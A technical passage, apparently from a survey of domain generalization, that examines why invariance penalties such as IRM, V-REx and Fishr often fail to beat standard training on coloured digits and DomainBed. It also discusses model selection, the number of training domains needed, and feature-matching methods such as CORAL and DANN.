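The same unstable scores affect the overall DomainBed average. With leave-one-domain-out selection, MMD led ERM by an average of 0.9 points across the seven datasets. Its 8.4-point lead on coloured digits contributes 1.2 points to that average lead, so MMD would have been slightly behind without this dataset.

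### What the oracle supplies

The oracle supplies labelled images with reversed colours. Scoring each finished model on them once shows whether colour still predicts the same label, which the training domains cannot show. A few dozen images would usually be enough to tell a model that scores 10% from one that scores 65%.

Access to the same oracle raised ERM's score on the reversed domain from 10.0% to 30.0%, and IRM's from 10.1% to 65.2%. The 20 ERM models differed only in ordinary settings such as learning rate, batch size and dropout, and none of these was enough to make the network rely mainly on shape. The IRM penalty therefore produced a candidate model that mostly ignores colour, while ordinary tuning did not.

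This is a fair comparison between two methods that both have labelled test data, but it isn't a win at domain generalization, where the test domain supplies no data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited access to the test labels because, as they point out, someone who had them could simply train on them. That person could also notice that the colours had reversed and convert the images to grey.

### The recipe behind the original result

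Ramé and colleagues report that the original IRM result used hyperparameters from a random search with 50 trials. The network had 390 units in each hidden layer and a learning rate of about 0.0005. The penalty weight stayed low for the first 190 steps and then jumped to about 91,257. Training stopped after 501 steps, and each step used all 25,000 images from each domain.

That penalty weight is almost 5,000 times the two-bit threshold. Some of the excess is understandable because, in Wang and colleagues' analysis, a penalty of finite weight shrinks a false cue without removing it. DomainBed's search could reach such values, but fewer than one draw in a hundred would have been as high as the original setting.

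The recipe also works for methods other than IRM, first V-REx and then the Fishr penalty. In a rerun by Ramé and colleagues, one version of Fishr reached 71.2% on the reversed colours, against 65.6% for IRM. Several changes to the data or the training procedure hurt the results more than switching methods does.

DomainBed trains on random batches of 8 to 512 images per domain instead of whole domains. The penalties need to detect a ten-point gap between the domains in how reliable colour is. Chance alone makes the measured gap vary by about six points with batches of 64, compared with about 0.3 points with 25,000 images. Ramé and colleagues suspected this was a problem and smoothed their statistics over successive batches. With this smoothing and oracle selection, Fishr's accuracy on the reversed domain rose from 34.0% to 58.9%. V-REx rose from 55.2% to 59.9%, which could be noise.

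Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, halved the training set to 12,500 images per domain. IRM's accuracy on reversed colours fell from 66.9% to 58.5%, and V-REx's from 68.6% to 61.3%. With a quarter of the images, both behaved even more like ERM. The IRM penalty was close to zero at all three training-set sizes, so a low penalty on the training data doesn't show that the model has stopped using colour.

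Ramé and colleagues also applied the original recipe to coloured digits without flipped labels. On the reversed colours, standard training (ERM) reached 91.8%, IRM 82.2% and V-REx 95.3%. IRM fell almost ten points behind ERM with the same penalty weight that had made it work on the noisy version.

Bae and colleagues added a second false cue, a small patch in one corner of each image that also predicted the label in training. When both cues reversed at test, IRM scored 13.4% and V-REx 13.5%.

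### The starting features

The 190 steps before the penalty takes effect are essential. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, tested nine specialized methods on coloured digits, including IRM and V-REx. They trained each network with plain ERM for 0 to 250 epochs before switching to the specialized method. They tried five penalty weights and chose the weight and the stopping point using accuracy on the reversed colours.

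Even with that help, all nine methods failed when they started from random parameters. IRM reached 54.0% and V-REx 53.1%, barely above chance, compared with 68.9% and 69.3% after ERM pretraining. A likely reason is that a model that always outputs zero has no IRM or V-REx penalty. If the penalty is strong from the first step, the network can end up close to that solution before it has learned to recognize digits. Pretraining gives the network features for both colour and shape, and the penalty can then push it to rely on shape instead of colour.

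The right amount of pretraining is hard to guess. Its effect varied irregularly between methods, and too much could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. ERM pretraining also teaches the network to rely on colour, so longer pretraining leaves more of that reliance for the specialized method to undo.

Zhang and colleagues then ran the opposite experiment. They trained a network on digits without the colour cue, so that it began with the correct solution, and continued training it on coloured digits with six of the specialized methods, each using the largest penalty weight in its search range. If the penalties enforced invariance, the networks should have continued to ignore colour. Instead, they started to use it, and their accuracy on reversed colours gradually fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either the penalties are too weak to keep the network at the correct solution or the constraints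 themselves allow solutions that use colour.

The penalties can therefore be too strong for a network that starts from random weights and too weak for one that has already reached the right solution. No single penalty weight can fix both problems, so researchers change the weight during training, as in the jump at step 190.

Zhang and colleagues propose an algorithm, Bonsai, that builds a wider set of features before any penalty is applied. It trains a first model and separates the examples that model gets right from those it gets wrong. It then trains another model to do well on both groups, so the new model has to find features the first one missed. After several rounds, a single network learns to reproduce the predictions of all the models, and its features become the starting point for IRM or another method. From this start, V-REx reached 70.3%, slightly better than after ERM pretraining,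 while IRM reached 66.5%, slightly worse. Better features make the outcome less dependent on luck in pretraining, but these figures show no consistent gain in accuracy over well-chosen ERM pretraining.

### Two losses in conflict

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, trace the tuning problem to a conflict between the two parts of the objective. On coloured digits, relying more on colour lowers the ordinary loss but raises the penalty. The gradients of the two terms often point in opposing directions, so reducing one increases the other. On a modified version of Colored MNIST, they found that IRM usually needed an exhaustive search over penalty weights and pretraining lengths to reach its best performance.

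Even an exhaustive search may not be enough. Chen and colleagues treat the ordinary loss and the penalty as two separate goals. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does at least as well on both and better on one. Adding the two terms with a fixed weight can miss some of these models altogether. Suppose there are three candidates:

| Model | Ordinary loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 |
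| B | 6 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

All three models are Pareto optimal. With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, the totals for A, B and C are $1+10\lambda$, $6+5\lambda$ and $10$. B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1, and it beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.8. No weight satisfies both, so someone who wants B's compromise will never find it by tuning $\lambda$.

In other cases, the invariant predictor that the researcher wants isn't Pareto optimal. Chen and colleagues give a two-bit example in which shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both training domains, while colour does so 89% of the time in one and 60% in the other. Some predictors that use colour also bring the IRMv1 penalty to zero, and one of them has a lower ordinary loss than the invariant predictor, so it scores better at every penalty weight. The original IRM constraint would exclude this predictor, so the fault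 lies in IRMv1's simplified penalty.

The proposed solution adds the V-REx penalty as a third goal. In this example, the penalty rules out the unwanted predictor because that predictor's losses differ between domains. The penalty also adds another weight to tune, so the proposed optimizer adjusts the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance.

### A different colouring scheme

In at least one published test, the IRM code that Arjovsky and colleagues released did not beat ERM on coloured digits. Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift*, gave each digit two colours of its own in training. For the IRM experiment, they kept two digits and divided the data into domains in two ways. The first used four domains, each with a single colour per digit. The second used two domains with the same colours in different proportions,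 60:40 in one and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM in either case, while ERM on grey images worked perfectly. Switching to a convolutional network, which is better suited to images, did not help.

Poor tuning is probably not the main reason for this result. In this scheme, each training colour belongs to only one digit, so a model that memorizes which colours go with which digit is always right in training. Its loss is the same in every training domain and no rescaling would improve it, so it incurs almost no IRM penalty. The domains differ in their proportions of colours but not in how colour relates to the label. Galstyan and colleagues had expected IRM to apply here, and their result shows that a plausible set of domains can easily lack the variation IRM needs.

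They also developed their own method, which uses the colour of each training image to penalize features that carry more information about colour than the digit itself reveals. They trained it on three digits and tested it on images with the training colours, with new colours, and with the training colours reassigned to the wrong digits. The accuracies below depend on which images they used to choose the hyperparameters and to decide when to stop training.

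| Images used for selection | Training colours | New colours | Reassigned colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training colours | 100.0 | 79.8 | 34.3 |
| New colours | 96.0 | 96.4 | 95.9 |

Even when a method uses information about which cue is false, selecting on validation images with familiar colours produces a model that relies on colour. Selecting on images with new colours produced a model that scored 95.9% on the reassigned colours, although no images with reassigned colours were used for selection. The validation data therefore didn't have to come from the test domain, as long as colour no longer predicted the digit as it had in training. But this approach requires someone to know that colour is the cue to change, and anyone who knows that could use grey images instead.

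### Is training-domain validation a fair test?

Defenders of invariance methods object that selecting models by training-domain accuracy ignores the shift these methods are meant to handle. If the false cue predicts the label better than the true one in training, this rule will lead to a model that uses the false cue, whatever the method. Ramé and colleagues make this argument and quote Damien Teney and co-workers, who say that validation data from the training distribution cannot, by definition, measure performance on a different one. They add that many models can do equally well in validation and behave very differently at test. They also consider oracle selection more realistic, because a sensible user would label a few examples from the new domain before relying on a model.

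The first part of this argument is clearly right for coloured digits. Training-domain validation can't favour a model for ignoring colour, so its scores don't show that the IRM penalty is useless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters, but they don't present training-domain validation as the right rule. The oracle doesn't give a user with no test data a rule they can apply. For a user who has labelled test data, the baseline should be ERM with the same labels, which it could also train on.

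A better answer would be a selection rule that needs only the training domains but uses more than accuracy. Bae and colleagues stop training when the domains' validation losses are close enough to each other. With this rule, their version of IRM reached 70.4% on reversed colours. Salaudeen and Koyejo train one set of features to be useful in every domain and another to capture what is specific to each. They report that choosing models by measures of independence between the two sets gave better models than standard validation. Chen and colleagues propose selecting models by the ordinary loss and the penalty together, and report improvements of up to 10% in the selected models on three DomainBed datasets.

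All of these selection rules require a judgement about how much accuracy to give up. The shape rule has equal losses across domains and the colour rule does not, but a model that guesses also has equal losses. A selection rule therefore has to weigh equality against accuracy, much as $\lambda$ does in training, and the right balance depends on whether colour will have the same relationship to the label in the new domain.

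## What must the training domains be like for an invariance penalty to work?

As the coloured digits showed, an invariance penalty needs training domains that differ in how the spurious features relate to the label, but not in how the invariant features relate to it. In linear models, the domains must also outnumber the spurious features and differ by more than sampling noise. Even then, a model that fits its training data perfectly can make the penalty ineffective.

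### When pooling the data is enough

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples ERM and IRM need under different kinds of shift. In the simplest case, covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between domains but the right answer for a given input does not. If an animal's shape determines the label and the background varies independently, the best rule on the pooled data ignores the background, so ERM and IRM learn the same rule.

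They also learn it at about the same speed. With probability $1-\delta$, the following numbers of examples are enough to bring the loss within $\nu$ of the best possible:

$$\text{ERM: }\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|\mathcal H|}{\delta}\qquad\qquad\text{IRM: }\ \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4|\mathcal H|}{\delta}$$

Here $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of candidate models and $L$ is an upper limit on the loss. The IRM formula applies when there are many candidates. With a million candidates and $\delta=5\%$, its value is only about 4% higher than that of the ERM formula.

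ERM and IRM learn different rules if the label causes the spurious feature, as when designers colour a digit according to its label, or if a hidden common cause (a confounder) affects both. In these cases ERM uses the spurious feature however much data it has. For linear and polynomial relationships, Ahuja and colleagues proved that IRM comes within a distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the invariant rule's coefficients, given enough varied domains and a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the distance therefore multiplies the required number of examples by 16. Getting enough domains can be harder, because the number required grows as $n^p$ for a polynomial of degree $p$ in $n$ inputs. A quadratic relationship with ten inputs needs on the order of 100 domains.

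Ahuja and colleagues tested this on four versions of the coloured digits, with 1,000 to 60,000 training examples. In the covariate-shift version, they left the labels unchanged and linked them to colour by keeping some combinations of digit and colour more often than others. Neither IRM nor ERM was clearly better on that version. IRM beat ERM on the original version, on one with a confounder and on a mixture of the two. In the confounded version, colour depended on whether the label had been flipped. IRM was wrong 45% of the time there, only slightly better than guessing, and ERM was wrong about 70% of the time.

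Ahuja and colleagues point out that images labelled by people may contain no features that the label causes. IRM offers no benefit on such data unless there is a confounder. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) proves a related result for linear regression. If the inputs include all the causes of the target and no hidden variable interferes, minimizing the average squared error already gives an invariant predictor.

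ERM can also do poorly in some domains because it minimizes average error. Suppose one rule is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while another is never wrong in half the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. ERM picks the second rule because its average error is only 25%. GroupDRO would pick the first because its worst-domain error is 30% rather than 50%. V-REx would also pick the first if it averages the risks across domains and gives their variance a weight above 0.8. But if new domains come from the same mix as the old ones, ERM's choice makes fewer mistakes overall.

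### More domains than spurious features

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) gives the clearest result on the number of domains. In its model, each example has some invariant features and $d_e$ spurious ones. All the features are normally distributed with means that depend on the label, and the means of the spurious features also depend on the domain. The learner receives a linear mixture of the features and has unlimited data from $E$ domains.

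*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that the best invariant predictor solves the IRM objective if and only if $E>d_e$, where $E$ is the number of training domains and $d_e$ is the dimension of the spurious features. When $E\le d_e$, some combination of spurious features looks invariant, and using it lowers the training loss. For this case, the result assumes that no domain's average is a linear combination of the others.

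Two spurious features and two domains are enough to show the problem. The table gives each feature's average for examples with label +1. The signs reverse for label −1, and each feature has noise of variance 1.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Training domain B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New domain | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each feature's link to the label changes between A and B, but the link between the features' sum and the label stays the same, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both domains and satisfies the IRM constraint. Suppose we add an invariant feature with an average of 1 and the same noise. On its own it gives an error of 16%, while the sum gives 1.7%. IRM will therefore use the sum, and in the new domain a rule based only on the sum is wrong 98% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved more generally that when $E\le d_e$, a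 rule that uses only spurious features can satisfy the IRM constraint and beat the best invariant predictor in every training domain where the combined spurious signal is strong enough.

Each additional domain has to differ from the others in a new direction. A third training domain with averages of 1 and 0 would solve the problem, because the sum would be 1 instead of 3, and no other combination of the two features has the same link to the label in all three domains. A third domain with averages of 1.5 and 1.5 would not help, because the sum would still be 3.

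Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given a number of domains that would be sufficient, but that number could grow with the number of raw inputs, such as pixels. The condition $E>d_e$ is less demanding because it depends only on the number of underlying spurious features, but it may still be hard to meet. PACS provides three training domains at a time, so the condition allows at most two spurious features, and photos and drawings can differ in far more than two ways.

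The original coloured digits have one spurious feature and two training domains, so they pass this test. When Bae and colleagues added a corner patch, there were two spurious features but still only two domains, and IRM failed. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because colours and patches aren't normally distributed, but it would suggest this failure.

### Nonlinear models can hide the spurious rule

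A linear model has to treat every input in the same way. A neural network can behave differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and Rosenfeld and colleagues used this freedom to construct a model that passes IRM's test without being invariant:

1. They draw a ball around the average spurious features of each class in each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all the training examples.
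2. Inside the balls, the model uses only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, it uses all the features, exactly as ERM would.

With 100 spurious features, this model can match the best invariant predictor on all but about four in a million training examples. Its IRM penalty is tiny, and its training loss can be slightly lower than the invariant predictor's. The number of examples needed to tell the two apart grows exponentially with the number of spurious features.

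In a sufficiently different domain, nearly all examples fall outside the balls. For example, with two training domains and noise of variance 1, the model behaves like ERM on at least 98% of examples once the new averages are about 34 units from the old ones. By comparison, a typical training example is about 10 units from its own average. If the link between the spurious features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the model can be wrong more than 95% of the time.

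This proves that such a model exists, but gradient descent might never find it. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on training domains that barely overlap, which lets a model tell them apart. A model can't do this with the coloured digits, because both training domains contain red and green versions of every digit.

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM generalizes only if the training domains roughly cover the range of possible domains, in which case ERM should do well too. However, training data can cover all the inputs without covering all the domains. The training data for the coloured digits contain every combination of shape and colour, but no domain in which colour usually disagrees with the label. ERM fails in such a domain, but the training data still contain information that IRM can use.

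Kamath and colleagues asked when a rule that is invariant across the training domains will stay invariant in new ones. It helps if a single formula describes how the probabilities change from domain to domain, as in the coloured digits, where only the colour-swap probability varies. If the formula is analytic, meaning that its values on any small interval determine it everywhere, then almost any two domains are enough to identify the invariant rules, at least when there are finitely many possible inputs. If the formula is only continuous, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the probabilities can behave differently just outside the range of the training data.

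### A loophole in IRMv1

The result for analytic formulas applies to the original IRM constraint. IRMv1, the practical version, checks only whether rescaling the output would lower the loss, and Kamath and colleagues found a two-bit problem where the wrong rule passes this check.

In their example, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time in both training domains, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Shape is therefore the better cue throughout. Let $a$ be the model's output when both cues point to the label +1, and $b$ its output when shape points to +1 and colour to −1. The outputs change sign when both cues do. With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty is zero in a domain where colour is wrong with probability $\beta$ if

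$$(0.9-0.8\beta)\,a^2+(0.1+0.8\beta)\,b^2=(0.9-\beta)\,a+(\beta-0.1)\,b$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta$. An equation of this kind that holds for two values of $\beta$ holds for all of them, so a third domain adds no information. There are four solutions:

| $a$ | $b$ | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Ignores the input |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Uses only shape |
| 0.96 | 0.29 | Uses both, mainly shape |
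| 0.29 | 0.96 | Uses both; colour counts against the label it suggests |

The third rule has the lowest training loss, so as the penalty weight grows, IRMv1 approaches it and relies more on colour than ERM does. When colour is wrong 90% of the time at test, the third rule has a loss of 0.38, compared with about 0.3 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape rule. More training domains would help only if they brought colour's average error rate above about 29%.

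ERM, the shape rule and the IRMv1 solution all follow shape when the cues disagree, so their accuracy is the same and the damage is limited to the model's confidence. In networks trained on coloured digits with these probabilities, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processed the grey digit and its colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem.

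Even the original IRM constraint can lead to a poor choice if there is more than one invariant rule. Kamath and colleagues constructed a problem with two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which takes the values −1, 0 and 1. In every domain, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given the first feature and $0.3X_2$ given the second, but no invariant rule can use both. A feature doesn't help predict the label when it is zero. $X_1$ is zero a third of the time in every domain, while how often $X_2$ is zero varies between domains. If $X_2$ is rarely zero in training, IRM selects it over $X_1$, and the model does worse than one that uses $X_1$ in a new domain where $X_2$ is usually zero.

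### How different the domains must be

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, measured how much the domains need to differ in the simplest case, with one false cue and two training domains. They kept the average colour-swap probability at 20% and varied the gap between the two domains' probabilities. The pooled data have the same distribution at every gap, so a larger gap can help IRM but not ERM.

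IRM beat ERM whenever there was a gap, and it did better than chance once the gap reached five percentage points. As the gap grew, its accuracy on the reversed colours approached the 70.6% of a model trained on grey images. The two-bit calculation suggests why small gaps are difficult. If average colour agreement stays fixed, the IRMv1 penalty on ERM's colour rule is proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap cuts the penalty to a quarter.

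More domains without a wider range did not help. Choe and colleagues spread the swap probabilities over 10% to 30% and divided the same training images among more domains:

| Training domains | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM accuracy on reversed colours | 70.1 | 69.6 | 68.3 | 68.4 |

The linear theory predicts this, because two domains are enough to expose a single spurious feature, and further domains between them add no new direction of change.

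The invariant feature doesn't have to be perfectly invariant. Choe and colleagues set the colour-swap probabilities at 10% and 20% and let the rate of flipped labels differ between the domains too. When the flip rates differed by five points, IRM still reached 70.4% accuracy. At ten points, shape and colour varied equally, and IRM fell to about 50%. With larger differences, it moved towards the colour rule. IRM apparently relies on whichever cue varies less, even if that cue is the spurious one.

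IRM also helped when colour was the weaker cue. With swap probabilities of 35% and 45%, colour agreed with the label 60% of the time on average, compared with 75% for shape. ERM still scored 61.6%, while IRM and the grey model both scored 71.6%. But when Choe and colleagues removed the flipped labels and restored the usual swap probabilities, ERM scored 92.7% and IRM 91.0%. They suggest that the difference between the domains was too small to matter when the true cue was so strong.

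The result also holds for text when the designers build in the same structure. Choe and colleagues took sentences from film reviews, flipped a quarter of the sentiment labels and added a full stop or an exclamation mark that matched the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. When the link between punctuation and label was reversed, a simple word-based model scored 30.4% with ERM and 61.4% with IRM. Training without the false cue gave 61.5%. They chose hyperparameters using accuracy on the reversed punctuation, so this is another case where IRM beat ERM under oracle selection.

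Zheng and Teng (2026) argue that large differences between domains help ERM as well, which could explain why it is so hard to beat. They changed one training domain of the coloured digits and measured accuracy on the reversed colours:

| Colour swaps in training | Average colour agreement | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 85% | 28.3 | 15.2 |
| 10% and 50% | 70% | 49.5 | 57.4 |

Both methods improved, and IRM went from well behind ERM to almost eight points ahead. But unlike Choe and colleagues, Zheng and Teng changed the average as well as the gap. In the second row, colour is less reliable than shape in the pooled data, which alone would make ERM rely on it less.

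Their regression example has the same ambiguity. A cause determines the target up to noise of variance 1, and a spurious input equals the target plus noise whose variance differs by domain. With three domains and variances of 1, 2 and 3, pooled least squares gives the spurious input a weight of 1/3. With thirty domains and variances from 1 to 30, the weight drops to 0.06, so ERM comes close to the invariant rule. ERM improves because the spurious input is noisier on average, rather than because the domains differ. The weight depends only on the average variance, so thirty identical domains with a variance of 15.5 would give the same result.

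Zheng and Teng also derive general bounds in which larger differences between domains correspond to fewer errors. They state these bounds for any learning method, which would include one that ignores its data, so the bounds can't explain why ERM in particular does well.

### How much data a small difference requires

With limited data, a real difference between domains is hard to distinguish from chance. Kamath and colleagues give an example with three domains, where shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time in all three and colour does so 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. With these exact probabilities, IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty learns to predict from shape. They then changed each probability by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might. No useful rule satisfied the constraint exactly after this change, and the method returned the model that always outputs zero. A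 moderate penalty weight can tolerate small discrepancies, so the weight should increase only as the amount of data does.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, turn this into a formula. Their data have $d$ dimensions, of which $k$ are invariant and $d-k$ are spurious. The separation $\gamma$ measures how much the domains differ. In the simplest case, it is the largest difference between two domains in the average of a single spurious feature. More generally, they compare the averages among examples with the same invariant features.

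For linear relationships with bell-curve noise, where the label shifts the spurious features by a different amount in each domain, the critical number of examples per domain is

$$n^*\ \propto\ \frac{k(d-k)}{E\,\gamma^2}$$

with $E$ again the number of domains. The product $k(d-k)$ is the number of values needed to specify which directions are invariant. With fewer than half of $n^*$ examples per domain, every method makes a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice $n^*$, some method can find the invariant directions, and its squared error shrinks in proportion to the amount of data.

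Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data needed. Doubling the number of domains halves the data needed from each one, but the total stays the same. If $\gamma$ is zero in this model, all the domains have the same distribution, and no amount of data can reveal which directions are invariant.

A large $\gamma$ doesn't guarantee success either, because it may come from a single spurious feature. The formula also assumes that the domains differ in every spurious direction, which requires at least $d-k+1$ domains, the same number Rosenfeld and colleagues found. With 20 dimensions, four of them invariant, that is 17 domains. Fewer can be enough if the spurious features vary in a simpler pattern.

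Even with enough data, finding the invariant direction may take too much computation. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which an exhaustive search finds it from a reasonable number of examples, but no fast algorithm can if their hardness assumption holds. They start from data in which a hidden combination of a few inputs predicts the label, and assume that no fast algorithm can find that combination. They copy these data into each domain and add one spurious input whose link to the label varies between domains. Any fast algorithm that found the invariant direction would also find the hidden combination, contradicting the assumption.

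They stress that the result is conditional and concerns specially constructed cases. It is also little evidence on whether IRM is better than ERM, because the spurious input in this construction is easy to detect. The hard part is finding the combination that predicts the label, which would be just as hard for ERM.

In their simulations with 20 features, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of invariant features that a method identified from 20% to 100%. Exhaustive search needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. The coloured-digit results are less convincing. These are accuracies on the test domain when the colour-swap probabilities differ by 40 points between the training domains, with standard deviations over five runs:

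| Training examples | ERM | IRM | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 69.0 ± 2.5 | 72.0 ± 2.2 | 82.0 ± 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 90.0 ± 1.2 | 91.0 ± 0.9 | 93.0 ± 0.8 |

IRM's lead shrinks from three points to one, and both leads are about one standard deviation. Zhou and colleagues emphasize that IRM gets closer to the grey model with more data, which fits their theory, but ERM closes the gap faster, gaining 21 points. If ERM had learned a colour rule, more data would not have corrected it. The grey model could not have reached 93% accuracy with the usual 25% of labels flipped, so shape must have been a much stronger cue than in the original dataset.

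Another of their comparisons raises doubts about where IRM's lead comes from. With 2,000 examples and no difference between the training domains, IRM's worst-group accuracy was 61%, against 54% for ERM. With a difference of 80 points, IRM reached 84% and ERM 76%. The lead was almost as large when the domains did not differ, so most of it probably came from something other than the difference between them, such as a general regularizing effect of the penalty.

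Zhou and colleagues suggest first training an ERM model and measuring how strongly each of its learned features correlates with the label in each domain. If the typical feature's correlation hardly changes across domains, they recommend collecting more varied domains before collecting more data. Their measure takes the median over features, so it could miss a single false cue whose correlation varies widely.

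### Why a perfect fit can defeat the penalty

Large networks can often fit every training example, including the mislabelled ones. Their loss is then close to zero in every domain, which leaves almost no differences between domains for V-REx to penalize and almost no slope for IRMv1 to penalize. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) proved in *Malign Overfitting* that the problem is not limited to these two penalties.

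They studied linear classifiers with many more inputs than examples. The data contain an invariant signal and a spurious one whose strength is multiplied by $\theta$, a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the domain. They judged each classifier by its error at the worst possible $\theta$. For suitable signal strengths and enough inputs, they showed that three things hold together, each with probability of at least 99%:

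- Some classifier fits all the training examples with room to spare.
- Every method that produces such a classifier has a worst-case error of at least 50%.
- A method that doesn't insist on a perfect fit can make the worst-case error as small as one likes.

The reason is easiest to see with $\theta=1$ in the first domain and $\theta=0$ in the second. A learned classifier is essentially a weighted sum of the training examples, with the signs adjusted for their labels. When there are very many inputs, the noise in one example has almost nothing in common with the noise in another, so fitting an example requires a positive weight on it. But every example from the first domain contains the spurious signal, so positive weights on all of them add that signal to the classifier. To cancel it, the weights in the first domain would have to sum to zero, and then the classifier could not fit all of those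 examples.

In this setting, some invariant classifier fits the training data perfectly, but the data don't contain enough information to distinguish it from the many other classifiers that fit equally well. A better penalty can't solve this as long as the method requires a perfect fit.

Wald and colleagues propose a two-stage method. The first stage fits a separate classifier to half the data from each domain. The second uses the other half to choose how much weight to give each of the two classifiers, subject to an invariance constraint. Because the second stage chooses only two numbers, it can't memorize the data. With $\theta=1$ in the first domain and $\theta=0$ in the second, the constraint leads it to drop the first classifier and keep the second, which has learned nothing from the spurious signal. If $\theta$ were −½ in the second domain, the right mixture would be one part of the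 first classifier to two parts of the second. The value of $\theta$ still has to differ between the domains, because otherwise no mixture would cancel the spurious signal.

In simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx, GroupDRO, CORAL and MMD all had clearly better worst-case accuracy than ERM when there were few input features. As the number of features grew, all five began to fit the training data perfectly and their advantage faded, until IRMv1 was almost identical to ERM. The two-stage method kept its advantage.

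Wald and colleagues found something similar on Waterbirds, using a penalty designed to equalize the rate of missed positives between land and water backgrounds. In a single-stage classifier, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit the training data perfectly. With two stages, it reduced the difference in rates by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features.

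On the original coloured digits, the flipped labels kept IRM far from a perfect fit. With clean labels, a large network can fit the training data perfectly without memorizing any wrong labels, and the penalty may then have little effect.

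## When does matching features or gradients across domains help?

Matching features across domains has produced small gains over standard training (ERM) on real images, most consistently with CORAL on Office-Home. In theory, it helps when class proportions and the distribution of useful features are similar across domains. IRM and V-REx compare how well a model predicts in each domain, while CORAL and the adversarial methods compare only the features. Fishr, a later method, compares the gradients that each domain produces during training.

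### CORAL

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalizes differences between domains in the statistics of their features. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, developed the neural network version for domain adaptation, where the learner has unlabelled images from the test domain. Their penalty is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_S-C_T\|_F^2$$

Here $d$ is the number of features, and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the features in the training and test domains. A covariance matrix shows how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The squared norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices.

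The DomainBed version compares only the training domains with each other. It also matches the feature averages $\mu$. For two domains $a$ and $b$, the penalty is, apart from constant factors,

$$\|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2+\|C_a-C_b\|_F^2$$

Suppose a single feature measures texture and has mean 3 and variance 4 in photos, and mean 1 and variance 1 in sketches. The penalty is $(3-1)^2+(4-1)^2=13$. The network can reduce it by computing texture differently in the two styles or by dropping the feature.

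Sun and Saenko point out that the penalty would also be zero if the network mapped every image to the same point. They therefore add it to the ordinary classification loss, which keeps the classes apart. On photos of 31 kinds of office object, their method reached an average accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 70.1% for the same network without adaptation. The penalty in that experiment directly reduced the difference between the training and test domains, but in domain generalization it reduces only the differences among training domains, so a new domain may still look different.

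### Adversarial matching

Two distributions can have the same averages and covariances and still differ in shape. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) targets any difference that a second network, the domain classifier, can detect. The classifier learns to predict an image's domain from its features, while the feature extractor learns to predict the image's label and increase the classifier's error. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) does this with a gradient reversal layer between the two, which passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back. The same training step therefore improves the domain classifier and changes the features in the direction that makes the domain harder to predict.

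The class-conditional version, C-DANN, matches features separately for each class. It compares dogs in photos with dogs in sketches, and horses with horses, so the domains can contain different proportions of dogs and horses without being penalized. This works because every training image has a label. The matching still can't include the test domain, whose images have no labels.

### Fishr

Fishr applies the idea behind CORAL to gradients. For each training example $i$ in domain $d$, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's parameters, that is, the direction in which this one example would change them. Ramé and colleagues compute the variance $v_d$ of these gradients in each domain, parameter by parameter, and penalize the distance from the average variance $\bar v$ over the $N$ domains:

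$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\|v_d-\bar v\|^2$$

With two classes, the gradient for the weight on feature $z_j$ is $(p-y)\,z_j$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of label 1 and $y$ is the true label. CORAL compares the distribution of $z_j$ alone across domains, while Fishr multiplies each feature by the prediction error before comparing, so Fishr's penalty depends on how the features relate to the labels.

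In the coloured digits example, about half the digits are red in each training domain, so a feature that records only colour has the same average and variance in both, and CORAL doesn't penalize it. If the features also include shape, the covariance between the two cues differs between the domains (0.4 in one and 0.3 in the other, with each cue coded as ±1). But dropping either cue removes the difference, and dropping shape lowers training accuracy less than dropping colour does.

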